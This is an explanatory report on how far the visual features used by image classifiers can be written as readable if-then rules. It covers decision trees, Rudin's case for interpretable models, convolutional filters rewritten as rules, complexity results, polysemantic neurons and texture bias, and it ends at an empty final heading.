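# Interpretable Rule Models and Deep Networks in Image Recognition: Which Visual Features Can Be Written as Checkable Conditions

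## Readable models and the features they need

In image recognition, a computer assigns labels to pictures, such as the digit written on a cheque, the species of a bird in a photograph, or whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. The most accurate systems for most of these tasks are deep neural networks, programs that depend on millions of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training on labelled examples. Nobody can tell why a network gave a particular answer by reading its weights. Rule models, an older family, consist of if-then statements that people can read, and they often do well on data such as medical records or loan applications. Pictures are harder for them because a rule is only as readable as the features it mentions, and a picture is stored as thousands of pixel brightness values.

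### Images, features and conditions

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel. A handwritten digit in a standard teaching dataset is 28 pixels wide and 28 high, which makes 784 numbers, each between 0 and 255. A colour photograph needs three such grids, for red, green and blue, so even a small one of 224 by 224 pixels takes 150,528 numbers.

A classifier is a procedure that takes an image's pixel grid and returns a label. A feature is a number or yes/no value that the classifier computes from the image and uses to choose the label, such as the brightness of one pixel or the number of holes in a drawn digit. A condition is a true-or-false test on a feature, such as "the drawing has more than one hole". A rule model is a classifier made of if-then conditions. It can be a decision tree, where each answer leads to the next question; a rule list, where the first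 rule that applies determines the label; or a rule set, where the order of the rules doesn't matter.

Here is a decision tree for drawings that show a 1, a 6, an 8 or a 9:

1. Does the drawing have more than one hole? If yes, the label is 8. If no, go to question 2.
2. Does it have a hole at all? If no, the label is 1. If yes, go to question 3.
3. Is the hole in the lower half of the drawing? If yes, the label is 6. If no, it is 9.

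A child could work through this tree, because no drawing needs more than three answers and each answer comes from looking at the drawing. Mistakes are also easy to trace. If someone draws a 6 with an open loop, the tree returns 1, and a reader who goes back over the questions will see that the drawing took the wrong branch at question 2.

The same kind of tree, trained on the raw pixel grid, has conditions like "the pixel in row 14, column 9 is brighter than 127". Anyone can check these too, but nobody learns anything about the digit from the answer. If the drawing moves two cells to the right, every reader still sees the same 6, but the pixel at row 14, column 9 now has a different brightness. A tree over pixels needs a great many branches to cope with all the positions, slants and pen widths in which people write a 6.

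*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes these two faults as failures of simulatability and decomposability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a node in a tree reads "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". The pixel tree is not decomposable even at its first node, and it soon grows too large to be simulatable.

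Lipton argued that rule models do not automatically have either property, since deep decision trees and unwieldy rule lists can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also noted that the total number of nodes in a tree may grow much faster than the length of the path that one input takes. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) adopts his definitions and caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

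### How well people follow rule models

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments on how much time is "reasonable" and what takes up that time, using rule sets of up to ten lines. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on outside knowledge. The technical report on the same experiments, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), gives a sample rule in which an alien who is calm, or who is nodding when it is sunny, gets spices, or vegetables and grains.

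Participants did three kinds of task: predicting the model's recommendation, verifying a recommendation, and judging whether a recommendation would stay right after one observation changed. The researchers recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 367. Most of the others had failed the practice questions. The table gives the estimated extra seconds that a correct answer took.

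| Added to the rule set | Medical version | Recipe version |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.17 | 1.01 |
| One more term in each line's output | 2.35 | 1.57 |
| One more newly defined concept | 6.04 | 5.88 |
| One more repetition of an input | 1.90 | 0.88 |

New concepts had a clear effect in both versions, while repetition had no detectable effect in either. The paper is inconsistent about length. Its text reports a significant effect only in the recipe version, but its regression table shows the stronger result in the medical version. The two estimates are close. None of these complications significantly affected accuracy, which Lage and colleagues attribute to having told participants to put accuracy before speed.

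A "concept" in this study was a combination of inputs that the rules used more than once. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the combination was written out inside the rule than when it had its own name and definition, although the researchers had expected the reverse. This is the most relevant finding for rules about images, since features such as "hole" or "line end" need definitions before two people will count them alike, and on these figures a definition adds about as much time as five or six extra lines. The comparison is loose because participants read the aliens' moods as words on the screen and did not have to look for anything in a picture.

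In an experiment reported in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping* (Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues, 2026), participants played soldiers at a checkpoint, watched video clips of approaching vehicles and classified each one as civilian or hostile. One group learned a decision tree with the same shape as the digit tree above, with three questions and a possible final answer after each. A vehicle with several occupants is civilian. Any other vehicle is hostile if it does not slow down. If it does slow down, the label depends on whether there are other signs of a threat, such as an intelligence warning. A second group learned a "complete" tree that goes through all three questions every time, and a third learned a table of the eight possible cases. All three models give the same answers, so they differed only in how easy they were to use.

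Each group had 62 people. The researchers excluded outliers from the error rates, leaving 58 per group, and the mean was 10.1% for the short tree, 12.6% for the complete tree and 13.1% for the table. All 62 people in each group also took a surprise test about 12 to 15 minutes after training, and 93.5% of the short-tree group reproduced their model perfectly, compared with 79.0% for the complete tree and 48.4% for the table. The researchers call all the effects large in the abstract, but in their tables they rate those for learning speed and error as small to medium-large. Even with three questions, a clear criterion and dozens of practice trials, the short-tree group got one vehicle in ten wrong under time pressure. Some of those errors may come from misjudging what was in the clip rather than losing track of the rules, but the error rate does not separate the two.

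Not all of the evidence favours short rules. In *Towards Interpretable Rule Learning*, Fürnkranz reports a crowdsourced study in which people found longer rules more plausible in two subject areas, while rule length had no relation to plausibility in two others. Finding a rule plausible is different from being able to apply it, so this does not overturn the timing results, but it does suggest that a rule can be quick to apply and still be unconvincing. Fürnkranz also points out that two conditions may pick out the same cases but differ in how well people understand them. For separating cities with a high quality of life from the rest, "in the first world" makes more sense to a reader than latitude, and latitude makes more sense than the number of records made there. A learning program that scores conditions only by how well they separate the cases does not favour the ones that make sense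 to people.

### The case for readable models

The best-known argument for building readable models is Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Such models are commonly explained by fitting a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin objects that the imitation cannot be fully faithful, because if it were, the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are.

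Other explanations are accurate but incomplete. A saliency map marks the parts of a picture that influenced a network, but not how the network used them. Rudin shows a map for a photograph of a husky beside one for the same photograph under the label "transverse flute", and the two look much alike. She also raises the practical objections that a judge or doctor who knows something that is not in the database cannot tell how to combine it with a black box's score, and that complicated models give people many chances to enter data wrongly.

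Her main exhibit is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending and that takes more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a rule list with three rules has similar error rates. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three; for everybody else it predicts no arrest. A program called CORELS found the list by searching for the rule list *f* that minimises

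error(*f*) + λ × size(*f*),

where error is the fraction of training cases that *f* gets wrong and size is the number of rules. With λ set to 0.01, a further rule earns its place only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. The search is hard in general, but on these data it took less than a minute.

Rudin concludes from cases like this that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability is often a myth. She makes this claim about structured data with meaningful features, such as age and prior offences. For images, she grants that deep learning has brought major gains and writes that "sparsity in pixel space does not make sense", so the method behind CORELS cannot be applied directly to pixels. She suggests instead a network that compares parts of an image with typical parts from training images, such as the head of a particular sparrow, though the network still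 learns what counts as similar.

Some image classifiers may not need readable models. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) counts handwriting recognition and the sorting of internet images among the low-stakes uses for which the field developed, and argues against black boxes in other uses. The stakes are higher with medical images. Rudin cites a network for reading X-rays whose output turned out to depend on the word "portable" in the image, which identified the machine that took the picture and was unrelated to the patient's lungs.

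Why should an accurate and simple model exist at all? Rudin's answer is the Rashomon-set argument, which borrows its name from Kurosawa's film about witnesses whose accounts of one event all differ. Take a family of possible models and let *f*\* be the most accurate. The Rashomon set contains every model *f* in the family with

error(*f*) ≤ error(*f*\*) + ε,

where ε is a small loss of accuracy that one is willing to accept. Any dataset is finite, so it cannot single out one model, and many that differ in their predictions will fall within the margin. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains some functions that simpler functions approximate well, and then those simpler functions are in the set too. Rudin offers this as a conjecture. Her evidence is that very different algorithms often score about the same on the same data.

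For images, the argument doesn't show that a readable model exists. A rule list with 20,000 conditions is simpler than a network with 60 million weights, but reading it once would take about six hours, at a little over one second per line, if the slope that Lage and colleagues measured held that far. The argument also doesn't show that the simpler model would use readable features. If the family consists of functions of pixels, its simplest accurate member is still a function of pixels. The usual evidence for a large Rashomon set is also weaker for images. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google found in 2020 that image classifiers which differed only in their random starting weights scored nearly the same on the ordinary test and quite differently on harder ones. That suggests a large Rashomon set, but every model they examined was a deep network.

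### Checkable conditions in place of pixels

One response is to keep the rule model and change its inputs. A person or a program first computes a modest number of features with plain meanings, such as "has two holes", "has a curved beak" or "is mostly green", and the rules use only those features. If the features carry enough information, the rules can stay short.

Rule learners have worked this way for decades on data that people had already put into words. A standard test set describes mushrooms by properties such as odour, gill colour and stalk surface. Fürnkranz reports rules that a program learned from it. The condition "the odour is foul" covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones, and "the gill colour is buff" covers 1,152 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. The rules are short because somebody had already examined each mushroom and recorded these properties. In 2008,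 Tao Shi and colleagues did something closer to image recognition, using three features designed from climate science to separate cloud from its background in Arctic satellite pictures.

Outside image recognition, *An alternative to the black box*, a paper on job scheduling, deliberately follows the same policy. It replaces "how much is the current job delayed?" with "is current job delayed?", turns a running count into "more than 50% of jobs scheduled", and allows at most three variables below the top of the tree. *Take 5* (2023), a paper on neural networks, takes a similar view. It argues that people can understand an image classifier's decision only if the features are interpretable and each decision uses very few of them. Its features are still learned by a network. Finding good features by hand takes expert work for every new subject, so some people would leave the search to an AI system,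 such as a language model that writes features as short programs.

This report calls the features that readable models need "human-computable", which is a working term, not an established one. A feature is human-computable if a person can find its value from the image by following written steps, and others who follow the same steps get the same value. The number of holes in a clean drawing is human-computable, but "looks friendly" is not, because no set of steps will bring people to agree on it.

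Read literally, the definition is too broad. It includes the brightness of a single pixel and any number inside a neural network, since someone could in principle write out the multiplications and additions that produce that number. The definition must therefore be combined with simulatability, which requires steps short enough for a person to carry out and few enough features for a person to follow the whole model.

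The checker, meaning the person or program that decides whether a condition holds, also matters. For the condition "the bird has a red crown", pixel arithmetic can measure redness exactly, but only after something else has found the crown. A person can find the crown and judge its color together, but slowly, and two people may disagree about a crown that is nearly orange. A neural network is fast and can be accurate, but its check is still opaque even though the rule is readable.

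An obvious objection is that the field tried hand-designed features for decades and gave them up. Before 2012, engineers usually wrote the features themselves and trained only the final classifier. That year, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network in the ImageNet challenge, a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A convolutional network learns its own small filters and slides them over the image. Its five best guesses omitted the right label for 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed features. Most of the field soon switched to learned features.

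Many of the engineered features that lost to learned ones were not readable, however. SIFT, one of the most widely used, describes a small patch of an image by 128 numbers that record how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions in each of sixteen cells. People designed every step of that calculation, but a condition such as "number 57 is above 0.2" means no more to a reader than a condition on a pixel. Lipton's requirement that inputs be individually interpretable rules out "highly engineered" features for the same reason. The gap of eleven percentage points therefore measures how much learned features improved on engineered ones, but not how well a rule model would perform if a person could check its conditions.

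## What a convolutional filter computes, and how long it is when written as rules

Each filter in a convolutional network is a small grid of learned weights, and a person can compute its output by hand. Restating the filter as readable conditions is much harder, and the difficulty depends on which terms the conditions may use.

### One filter, worked by hand

This example uses a six-by-six-pixel image of an upright stroke, with 1 for ink and 0 for blank paper, and a filter of three by three weights.

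```
Image             Filter
0 0 1 0 0 0       -1  2 -1
0 0 1 0 0 0       -1  2 -1
0 0 1 0 0 0       -1  2 -1
0 0 1 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0
```

The network places the filter over the top left corner, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, and adds the nine products. The stroke lies under the filter's right-hand column, so the sum is −1 − 1 − 1 = −3. One step to the right, the stroke lies under the middle column, and the sum is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. The filter fits in four positions across and four down, which gives sixteen sums. The network then replaces every negative sum with 0, a step called ReLU, and often shrinks the result by pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each two-by-two block.

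```
Sums              Negatives cut     Pooled
-3  6 -3  0       0 6 0 0           6 0
-3  6 -3  0       0 6 0 0           4 0
-2  4 -2  0       0 4 0 0
-1  2 -1  0       0 2 0 0
```

In symbols, the activation at row *r* and column *c* is

a(r, c) = max(0, b + Σ w(i, j) · x(r + i, c + j)),

where *w* holds the nine weights, *x* the pixels, and *b* is a learned constant called the bias, which is 0 here.

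A second layer takes the pooled grid as its input. Suppose its filter has the weights 1 and −1 in each of its two rows and a bias of −5. Its output is 6 − 0 + 4 − 0 − 5 = 5. A unit "fires" when its output is above zero, and this one fires for a long upright stroke in the left half of the picture. In a real network, a second-layer filter takes the output grids of all the first-layer filters as input, so if there are 64 first-layer filters, a three-by-three filter in the second layer has 576 weights.

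Pooling reduces the result's sensitivity to small shifts but doesn't eliminate it. The pooled grid doesn't change if the stroke moves one pixel to the left, but if it moves one pixel to the right, the 6 and the 4 move into the other column, the second filter's sum falls to −15, and its output is 0. Full-sized networks have the same weakness. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012) reports a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. Adding copies of the training pictures, randomly shifted by at most 5%, cut a network's error from 28% to 20%.

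One filter at one position is called a neuron. In the example, a first-layer neuron depends on nine pixels, a pooled value depends on a four-by-four square, and the second-layer neuron depends on the whole image. If every stage of a network has a three-by-three filter followed by two-by-two pooling, the neurons of the first four stages depend on squares 3, 8, 18 and 38 pixels wide. Nine black-and-white pixels can form 512 patterns, and a person could list the ones that make a first-stage neuron fire. The 64 pixels that a second-stage neuron depends on can form about 18 billion billion patterns, which is too many to list.

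### Why a tree over raw pixels fails

A decision tree on pixels has no counterpart to the sliding filter. A branch with ten tests on a 28-by-28 drawing checks at most ten pixels, and its result is the same whatever the other 774 contain. Each test is also tied to a fixed pixel, so if the stroke in the small image above moves by one column, every test it passed now fails. The tree has to learn each of the stroke's 18 possible positions separately, from the training images that reach that branch. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) notes that the lower nodes of a tree receive only a very small fraction of the training data. A filter uses the same nine weights everywhere, so a stroke in one corner of a training image also improves its response to strokes in the other corners.

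Each node of the trees in that paper computes a weighted sum of all the pixels, so no branch ignores most of the image. But the weights are still tied to fixed positions, and lower nodes still learn from less of the training data. On handwritten digits, such a tree of depth eight reached at most 94.45% accuracy when trained on the true labels, compared with 99.21% for a network with two convolutional layers.

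A good test score can hide the problem when the objects in the test images all sit in the same place. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) trained sets of small trees to tell pairs of traffic signs apart. On one pair, the error was below 1%, but the trees relied mainly on a few pixels. The paper warns that shifting the images by several pixels "would completely ruin" the result.

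The gap is larger for photographs. *Deep Forest* (2017) reports 50.17% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a random forest, a large set of trees that vote, and quotes 93.57% for a deep convolutional network called ResNet. Guessing would give 10%. In the same paper, forests that scanned each image through sliding windows, repeating a local test as convolution does, scored between 61.78% and 69.00%. By 2024 the best published result on CIFAR-10 was 99.5%, according to *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* (2024).

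*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) gave an ordinary decision tree the features computed by a trained ResNet instead of raw pixels. The tree scored 93.97% on CIFAR-10, one percentage point below the ResNet itself. So with ten classes, the lower accuracy of a tree that uses raw pixels comes almost entirely from its inputs. With 200 classes the gap was larger, with the tree at 52.09% and the ResNet at 64.13%.

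Such a tree can also be large. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) fitted a tree with one feature per question to the features of VGG16, another convolutional network. The tree was 54 levels deep, had 1,381 nodes and misclassified 21.2% of the test images. Each question tested a learned feature, so a reader would still have to find out what those features were.

### The same filter as a list of rules

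We can find out by writing the filter as conditions. The easiest case is a filter that compares nine black-and-white pixels with a template, such as a plus sign, and fires when at least five match. If black pixels are 1 and white pixels are 0, the five cells of the plus have a weight of 1 and the four corners have a weight of −1. A white corner also counts as a match, so the number of matches is the weighted sum plus 4, and the filter fires when the sum is at least 1.

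If the rules may use only "and" and "or", each rule names five cells and requires all of them to match. There are C(9,5) = 126 ways to choose five cells out of nine, so the rule set has 126 rules. All of them are needed, because for every choice of five cells there is a pattern that matches in exactly those five, and only one rule covers it. A five-by-five filter that needs 13 matches out of 25 requires C(25,13) = 5,200,300 rules, which would take about 60 days to read without a break at one second per rule.

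A decision tree does no better, since it keeps a separate branch for every sequence of matches and mismatches. But after the first four pixels, only the number of matches so far matters. Merging branches with the same count turns the tree into a decision diagram, which is much smaller.

| Test | Rules with "and" and "or" | Leaves in a decision tree | Questions in a merged diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
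| At least 5 of 9 match | 126 | 252 | 25 |
| At least 13 of 25 match | 5,200,300 | 10,400,600 | 169 |

The 126 rules cover only one position of the filter. In a 28-by-28 image it fits in 26 × 26 = 676 positions, so the condition "the pattern occurs anywhere" needs up to 676 × 126 = 85,176 rules. Overlapping windows can produce duplicate rules. If the template is a solid block of ink, for instance, the same five pixels can lie in two windows, and removing the repeats leaves 77,376 rules.

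If the rule language included "at least" and "somewhere", the whole test would fit in one sentence: somewhere in the image there is a three-by-three window in which at least five pixels match a plus sign. A person could check that by sliding a card with a hole in it over an enlarged printout. The network already performs both operations. A weighted sum with a threshold counts matching pixels, and pooling over yes/no values is a logical "or", meaning "somewhere in this block". The list of 85,176 rules is long because the rule language lacks these operations, so its length is a poor measure of how complicated the test is.

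Permitting some mistakes doesn't rescue the plain rule set. Amano (2009), in *Bounds on the Size of Small Depth Circuits for Approximating Majority*, studied the condition "at least half of *n* yes/no values are yes" when the rules may be wrong on a fixed small share of all possible inputs. Earlier work by Ryan O'Donnell and Karl Wimmer had shown that an "or" of "ands" still grows exponentially with √n. Amano proved that with *d* alternating layers of "and" and "or" the necessary size is

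exp(Θ(n^(1/(2d−2)))),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Two layers give the square root, three give the fourth root, and four the sixth root. The theorem treats all inputs as equally likely, which real images are not. Its practical meaning is that nested definitions shorten a rule set. They are not free for the reader, however, since a newly defined concept cost the participants in Lage and colleagues' experiments about six seconds.

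The measured size of a model also depends on the vocabulary used to describe it. *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) proposes a common scale, "decision complexity", which counts the nodes of a tree and the connections of a neural network. On that scale, one three-by-three filter on a 28-by-28 image has 6,084 connections (676 positions × 9 weights), although a person applying it needs to remember only the nine weights and the instruction to use them at every position.

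### Uneven weights and weak contributions

Learned weights are seldom all 1 or −1. Sometimes the difference is harmless. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give the example of a neuron with three yes/no inputs that fires when

1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52.

If C is 0, either A or B is enough, and if C is 1, A and B must both be present. Replacing the decimals with weights of 1, 1 and −1 and a threshold of 1 would not change the neuron's output.

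With more inputs, the decimals in the weights matter. For a neuron with *n* inputs and arbitrary weights, the known upper limit on the size of an exact diagram is about 2^(n/2), which is far too large to be practical for 256 pixels. If the weights and the threshold *T* are whole numbers, the size is at most proportional to n × (|T| + Σ|w|). Decimals can be scaled up and rounded to whole numbers, but each further decimal place makes the weights ten times larger, and the limit grows with them. Shi and colleagues tried this on one neuron that separates a handwritten 0 from a 1 in images of 16 by 16 pixels. The neuron was right 97.8% of the time with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. With five digits, the computer ran out of memory in all ten attempts.

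The same researchers converted a complete but very small convolutional network into an exact logical diagram. The network had a three-by-three filter layer, a two-by-two filter layer and a single output, and every neuron gave only 0 or 1. It told the digit 0 from the digit 1 with 98.74% accuracy, and its diagram had 5,900 nodes. The size of the diagram, and so the length of the rule, depended partly on the network's random starting weights. Two networks of the same design, trained from different starting weights to tell 1 from 2, produced diagrams of 1,298 and 203 nodes, with accuracies of 98.18% and 96.93%.

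Using the diagram, the researchers could find, for any image, the smallest set of pixels that guarantees the network's answer. For one handwritten 0, three white pixels were enough. They then filled in the other 253 pixels so that the image looked like a 1, and the network still classified it as a 0. The rule is a perfect translation of the network into logic, but nobody would accept it as a description of a zero. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) also reports that the technique can handle networks with hundreds of inputs, whereas a small colour photograph would need about 150,000.

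In larger networks, a filter's rule can be hard to check even when it can be written as a count. The last convolutional layers of VGG16 have 512 filters each, and every filter adds up 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 weighted inputs. Suppose that a hundred of these inputs can contribute 0.1 each and that the neuron needs a total of 5, so any fifty of them are enough. The rule "at least fifty of these hundred" is short, but the reader has to check a hundred conditions, each of which is the output of another filter. If the contributions range from 0.02 to 0.3, a simple count no longer works, and the rule has to list the weights. The reader also needs a name for what each input detects, which many neurons don't have because they respond to several unrelated things.

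Some filters can nearly be described in one sentence. In InceptionV1, a Google network from 2014, one early neuron has large negative weights on the colour filters before it and few other large weights, so it fires roughly where no colour is present. Allowing the expression "none of these" in a rule also makes the rule considerably shorter.

In *Computational experiments with cellular-automata generated images reveal intrinsic limitations*, Lei, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024) used artificial images to study whether a network could learn something that has no short description in any vocabulary. They built each image row by row from a randomly drawn lookup table, which set every pixel according to a pixel in the row above and that pixel's neighbours. Three kinds of convolutional network had to tell these images from shuffled copies. The networks did this almost perfectly for tables with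 two pixel values and two neighbours, which have eight entries, but their accuracy dropped sharply towards guessing as the tables grew.

The largest tables had six values and twenty neighbours, or about 22 million billion entries. No learning method could have filled in such a table from 4,000 images, which contain some 200 million pixels, so we can learn little about networks in particular from that end of the curve. But the experiment suggests that when a network succeeds on real photographs, it has found regularities far simpler than an arbitrary table, though people may still lack words for them.

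### How hard it is to answer questions about a network

A computer might answer specific questions about a network even if nobody can read the network as rules. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how much computation such questions take for different kinds of model with yes/no inputs. Its multilayer networks use ReLU, and its "trees" include decision diagrams with merging branches, provided no path tests the same feature twice. "Easy" in the table means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For the other entries, no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

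| Question | Trees and diagrams | Single neuron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to this input that alters the answer? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Do these feature values alone settle the answer? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of feature values that settles it? | NP-complete | Easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs with these feature values get a "yes"? | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

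NP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and coNP-complete problems are the hardest whose counterexamples it can check quickly. Complexity theorists believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than either, and #P-complete counting problems are harder still. The three-pixel explanation of the handwritten 0 answers the third question, so hard problems can be solved when the network is small enough.

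In every row of the table, trees and diagrams are in an easier class than multilayer networks, which supports the common view that trees are easier to explain. Even for trees and diagrams, though, it is hard to find the smallest set of feature values that settles the answer. The first three questions are easier for a single neuron than for a multilayer network, but counting is equally hard for both. Barceló and colleagues also show that some questions are harder for deep networks than for shallow ones. They do not claim that their measure captures what people mean by interpretability.

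A question counts as "easy" relative to the size of the model. Checking a tree with ten million leaves takes time proportional to the number of leaves, while the neuron it replaces has 25 weights. Converting a filter into a tree can therefore make every question formally easy but produce a model too large to use. The results for networks are also worst cases over all possible weights. A convolutional network is a multilayer network in which many weights are zero and the rest repeat, so particular ones may be easier to check than the table indicates.

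### Vision transformers

Many recent image classifiers are vision transformers, which replace the sliding filter. A typical one cuts the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and computes a list of weighted sums for each patch. For a colour image, each sum has 768 weights, so the term-counting problem also applies here, on a larger grid. Later layers mix information between patches through attention, and the network computes how strongly to mix them separately for each picture.

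This makes translation into rules harder. A convolutional filter has fixed weights that can be printed, but a rule for attention would also have to state how the weights are computed from the image. Any patch can also influence any other from the first attention layer onwards, so there is no early stage in which each number depends only on a small window. The theorems of Barceló and colleagues do not cover attention, so the formal comparison with trees does not carry over automatically. *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* notes that some transformers take the output of a convolutional network as input instead of raw patches. The argument about filters still applies to the convolutional part of those models.

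## Learned features that are hard to describe

People have no words for some learned features, so a rule that tests one of them is unreadable even if it has only one condition.

### Neurons with several meanings

Neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on studying networks one neuron at a time, gives this neuron, 4e:55, as an example of a polysemantic neuron, meaning one that responds to several unrelated things. To test whether cat faces and car fronts share some subtle shape, researchers had a computer gradually adjust a picture to increase the neuron's output. The resulting pictures showed cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no common form.

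A person could still check the condition "the picture shows a cat's face, a cat's legs or the front of a car", but the weights that connect such a neuron to the next layer are harder to interpret. At any one position, a single weight connects one neuron to another. If each neuron has five meanings, that weight creates 25 links between meanings, and nobody can consider them separately because they share one number. A large weight leading out of 4e:55 might help to detect cars and have only an incidental effect on cats, which other weights cancel. A filter with 512 such inputs would have 12,800 links at each position.

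Olah and colleagues also found a case where features become mixed from one layer to the next. A neuron in the layer mixed4c detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such neuron and spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They call this superposition and suggest that it saves neurons, because a later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear together.

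Suppose a layer has four neurons and must record six features, and each feature makes a different pair of neurons fire.

| Feature | Neurons that fire |
|---|---|
| Dog | 1 and 2 |
| Car | 3 and 4 |
| Boat | 1 and 3 |
| Clock | 2 and 4 |
| Chair | 1 and 4 |
| Bird | 2 and 3 |

Each neuron now responds to three of the six things. If the picture contains only one of them, the pair of neurons that fires identifies it. If it contains a dog and a car, all four neurons fire, exactly as they would for a boat and a clock.

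Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, put this into a general formula. Each feature *i* has a direction v(i), which is a list of numbers saying how strongly it drives each neuron, and a strength a(i) in the given picture. The layer's activations are the sum h = Σ a(i) · v(i). To read off feature *j*, the next layer multiplies *h* by v(j) and adds up, which gives

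v(j) · h = a(j) + Σ a(i) × (v(j) · v(i)),

where the sum covers all the other features. The first term is the right answer and the sum is interference. In the example, with directions scaled to length 1, two features that share a neuron have v(j) · v(i) = ½. A dog alone therefore gives a reading of 1 for "dog" and ½ for "boat", and a bias of −½ removes the false reading. A dog and a car together give a reading of 1 for "boat", which no bias can separate from a real boat.

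Superposition must occur somewhere in most image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues point out that ResNet-18 computes its scores for 1,000 ImageNet categories from only 512 numbers, so some of the 1,000 category directions must overlap. This argument applies to the last layer and can't be used to estimate what share of the neurons in the middle of a network are polysemantic.

### Textures and small patches

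A feature can also be hard to name because people do not use it themselves. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) provides evidence of this from 1,280 pictures made by combining the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. When their answer matched either the shape or the surface, it matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for the convolutional network ResNet-50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for three other networks.

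The preference for texture over shape came more from the training pictures than from the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped identify objects. The same kind of network, trained on these pictures, followed shape 81% of the time.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, showed that a network can classify photographs fairly accurately without using overall shape. Their BagNets score each small square of a photograph separately for every category and then average the scores, ignoring where the squares were. The right label was among the five best guesses for 87.6% of the photographs with squares of 33 by 33 pixels, and for 80.5% with squares of 17 by 17 pixels. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 92.9% in tests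 by Geirhos and colleagues.

Because the scores add up, Brendel and Bethge could look for the squares that counted most. For the tench, a large fish, these often showed fingers in front of a greenish background, since anglers hold the fish up for the camera. This cue is surprising, but a person can easily describe it and check for it. However, a deep network still produces the score for each square, so people can follow only how the scores are added.

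Later work has made the contrast between texture and shape less certain. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to name the shapes and textures in the mixed pictures. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. When convolutional networks could choose from all their categories, they named the intended shape in 4% of the pictures and the intended texture in 21%, so most of their answers matched neither. People agreed much more about textures, at 0.80, in new pictures made from categories with a distinctive surface or outline, such as strawberries and hourglasses. Agreement about shapes in these pictures was 0.98.

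The mixed pictures also had texture all over the background. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking it out substantially raised the shape scores across 86 networks.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dropped the mixed pictures and removed one kind of information at a time. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut the picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces. With a six-by-six grid, which also breaks up small shapes, it kept only 28%, while twenty human participants kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. Modern training methods raised the share of accuracy kept with the six-by-six grid from 28% to 62%.

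However, shuffling 36 pieces may simply do more damage than smoothing. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) estimated damage by measuring how well a fixed set of hand-designed features could still separate the categories, then compared blurring with bending the picture at equal estimated damage. All five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blurring, which again suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape. But blurring also harms shape. In a trial by Jiang and colleagues, it cut one of two shape measures to 57% of its original value.

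Good evidence shows that deep networks can classify photographs from small local pieces. It remains unsettled whether to call the information they use texture or local shape, and the answer depends partly on how experiments remove each one. Either way, a rule about an object's overall outline may be correct and still poorly describe what such a network does.

### Patterns people cannot see

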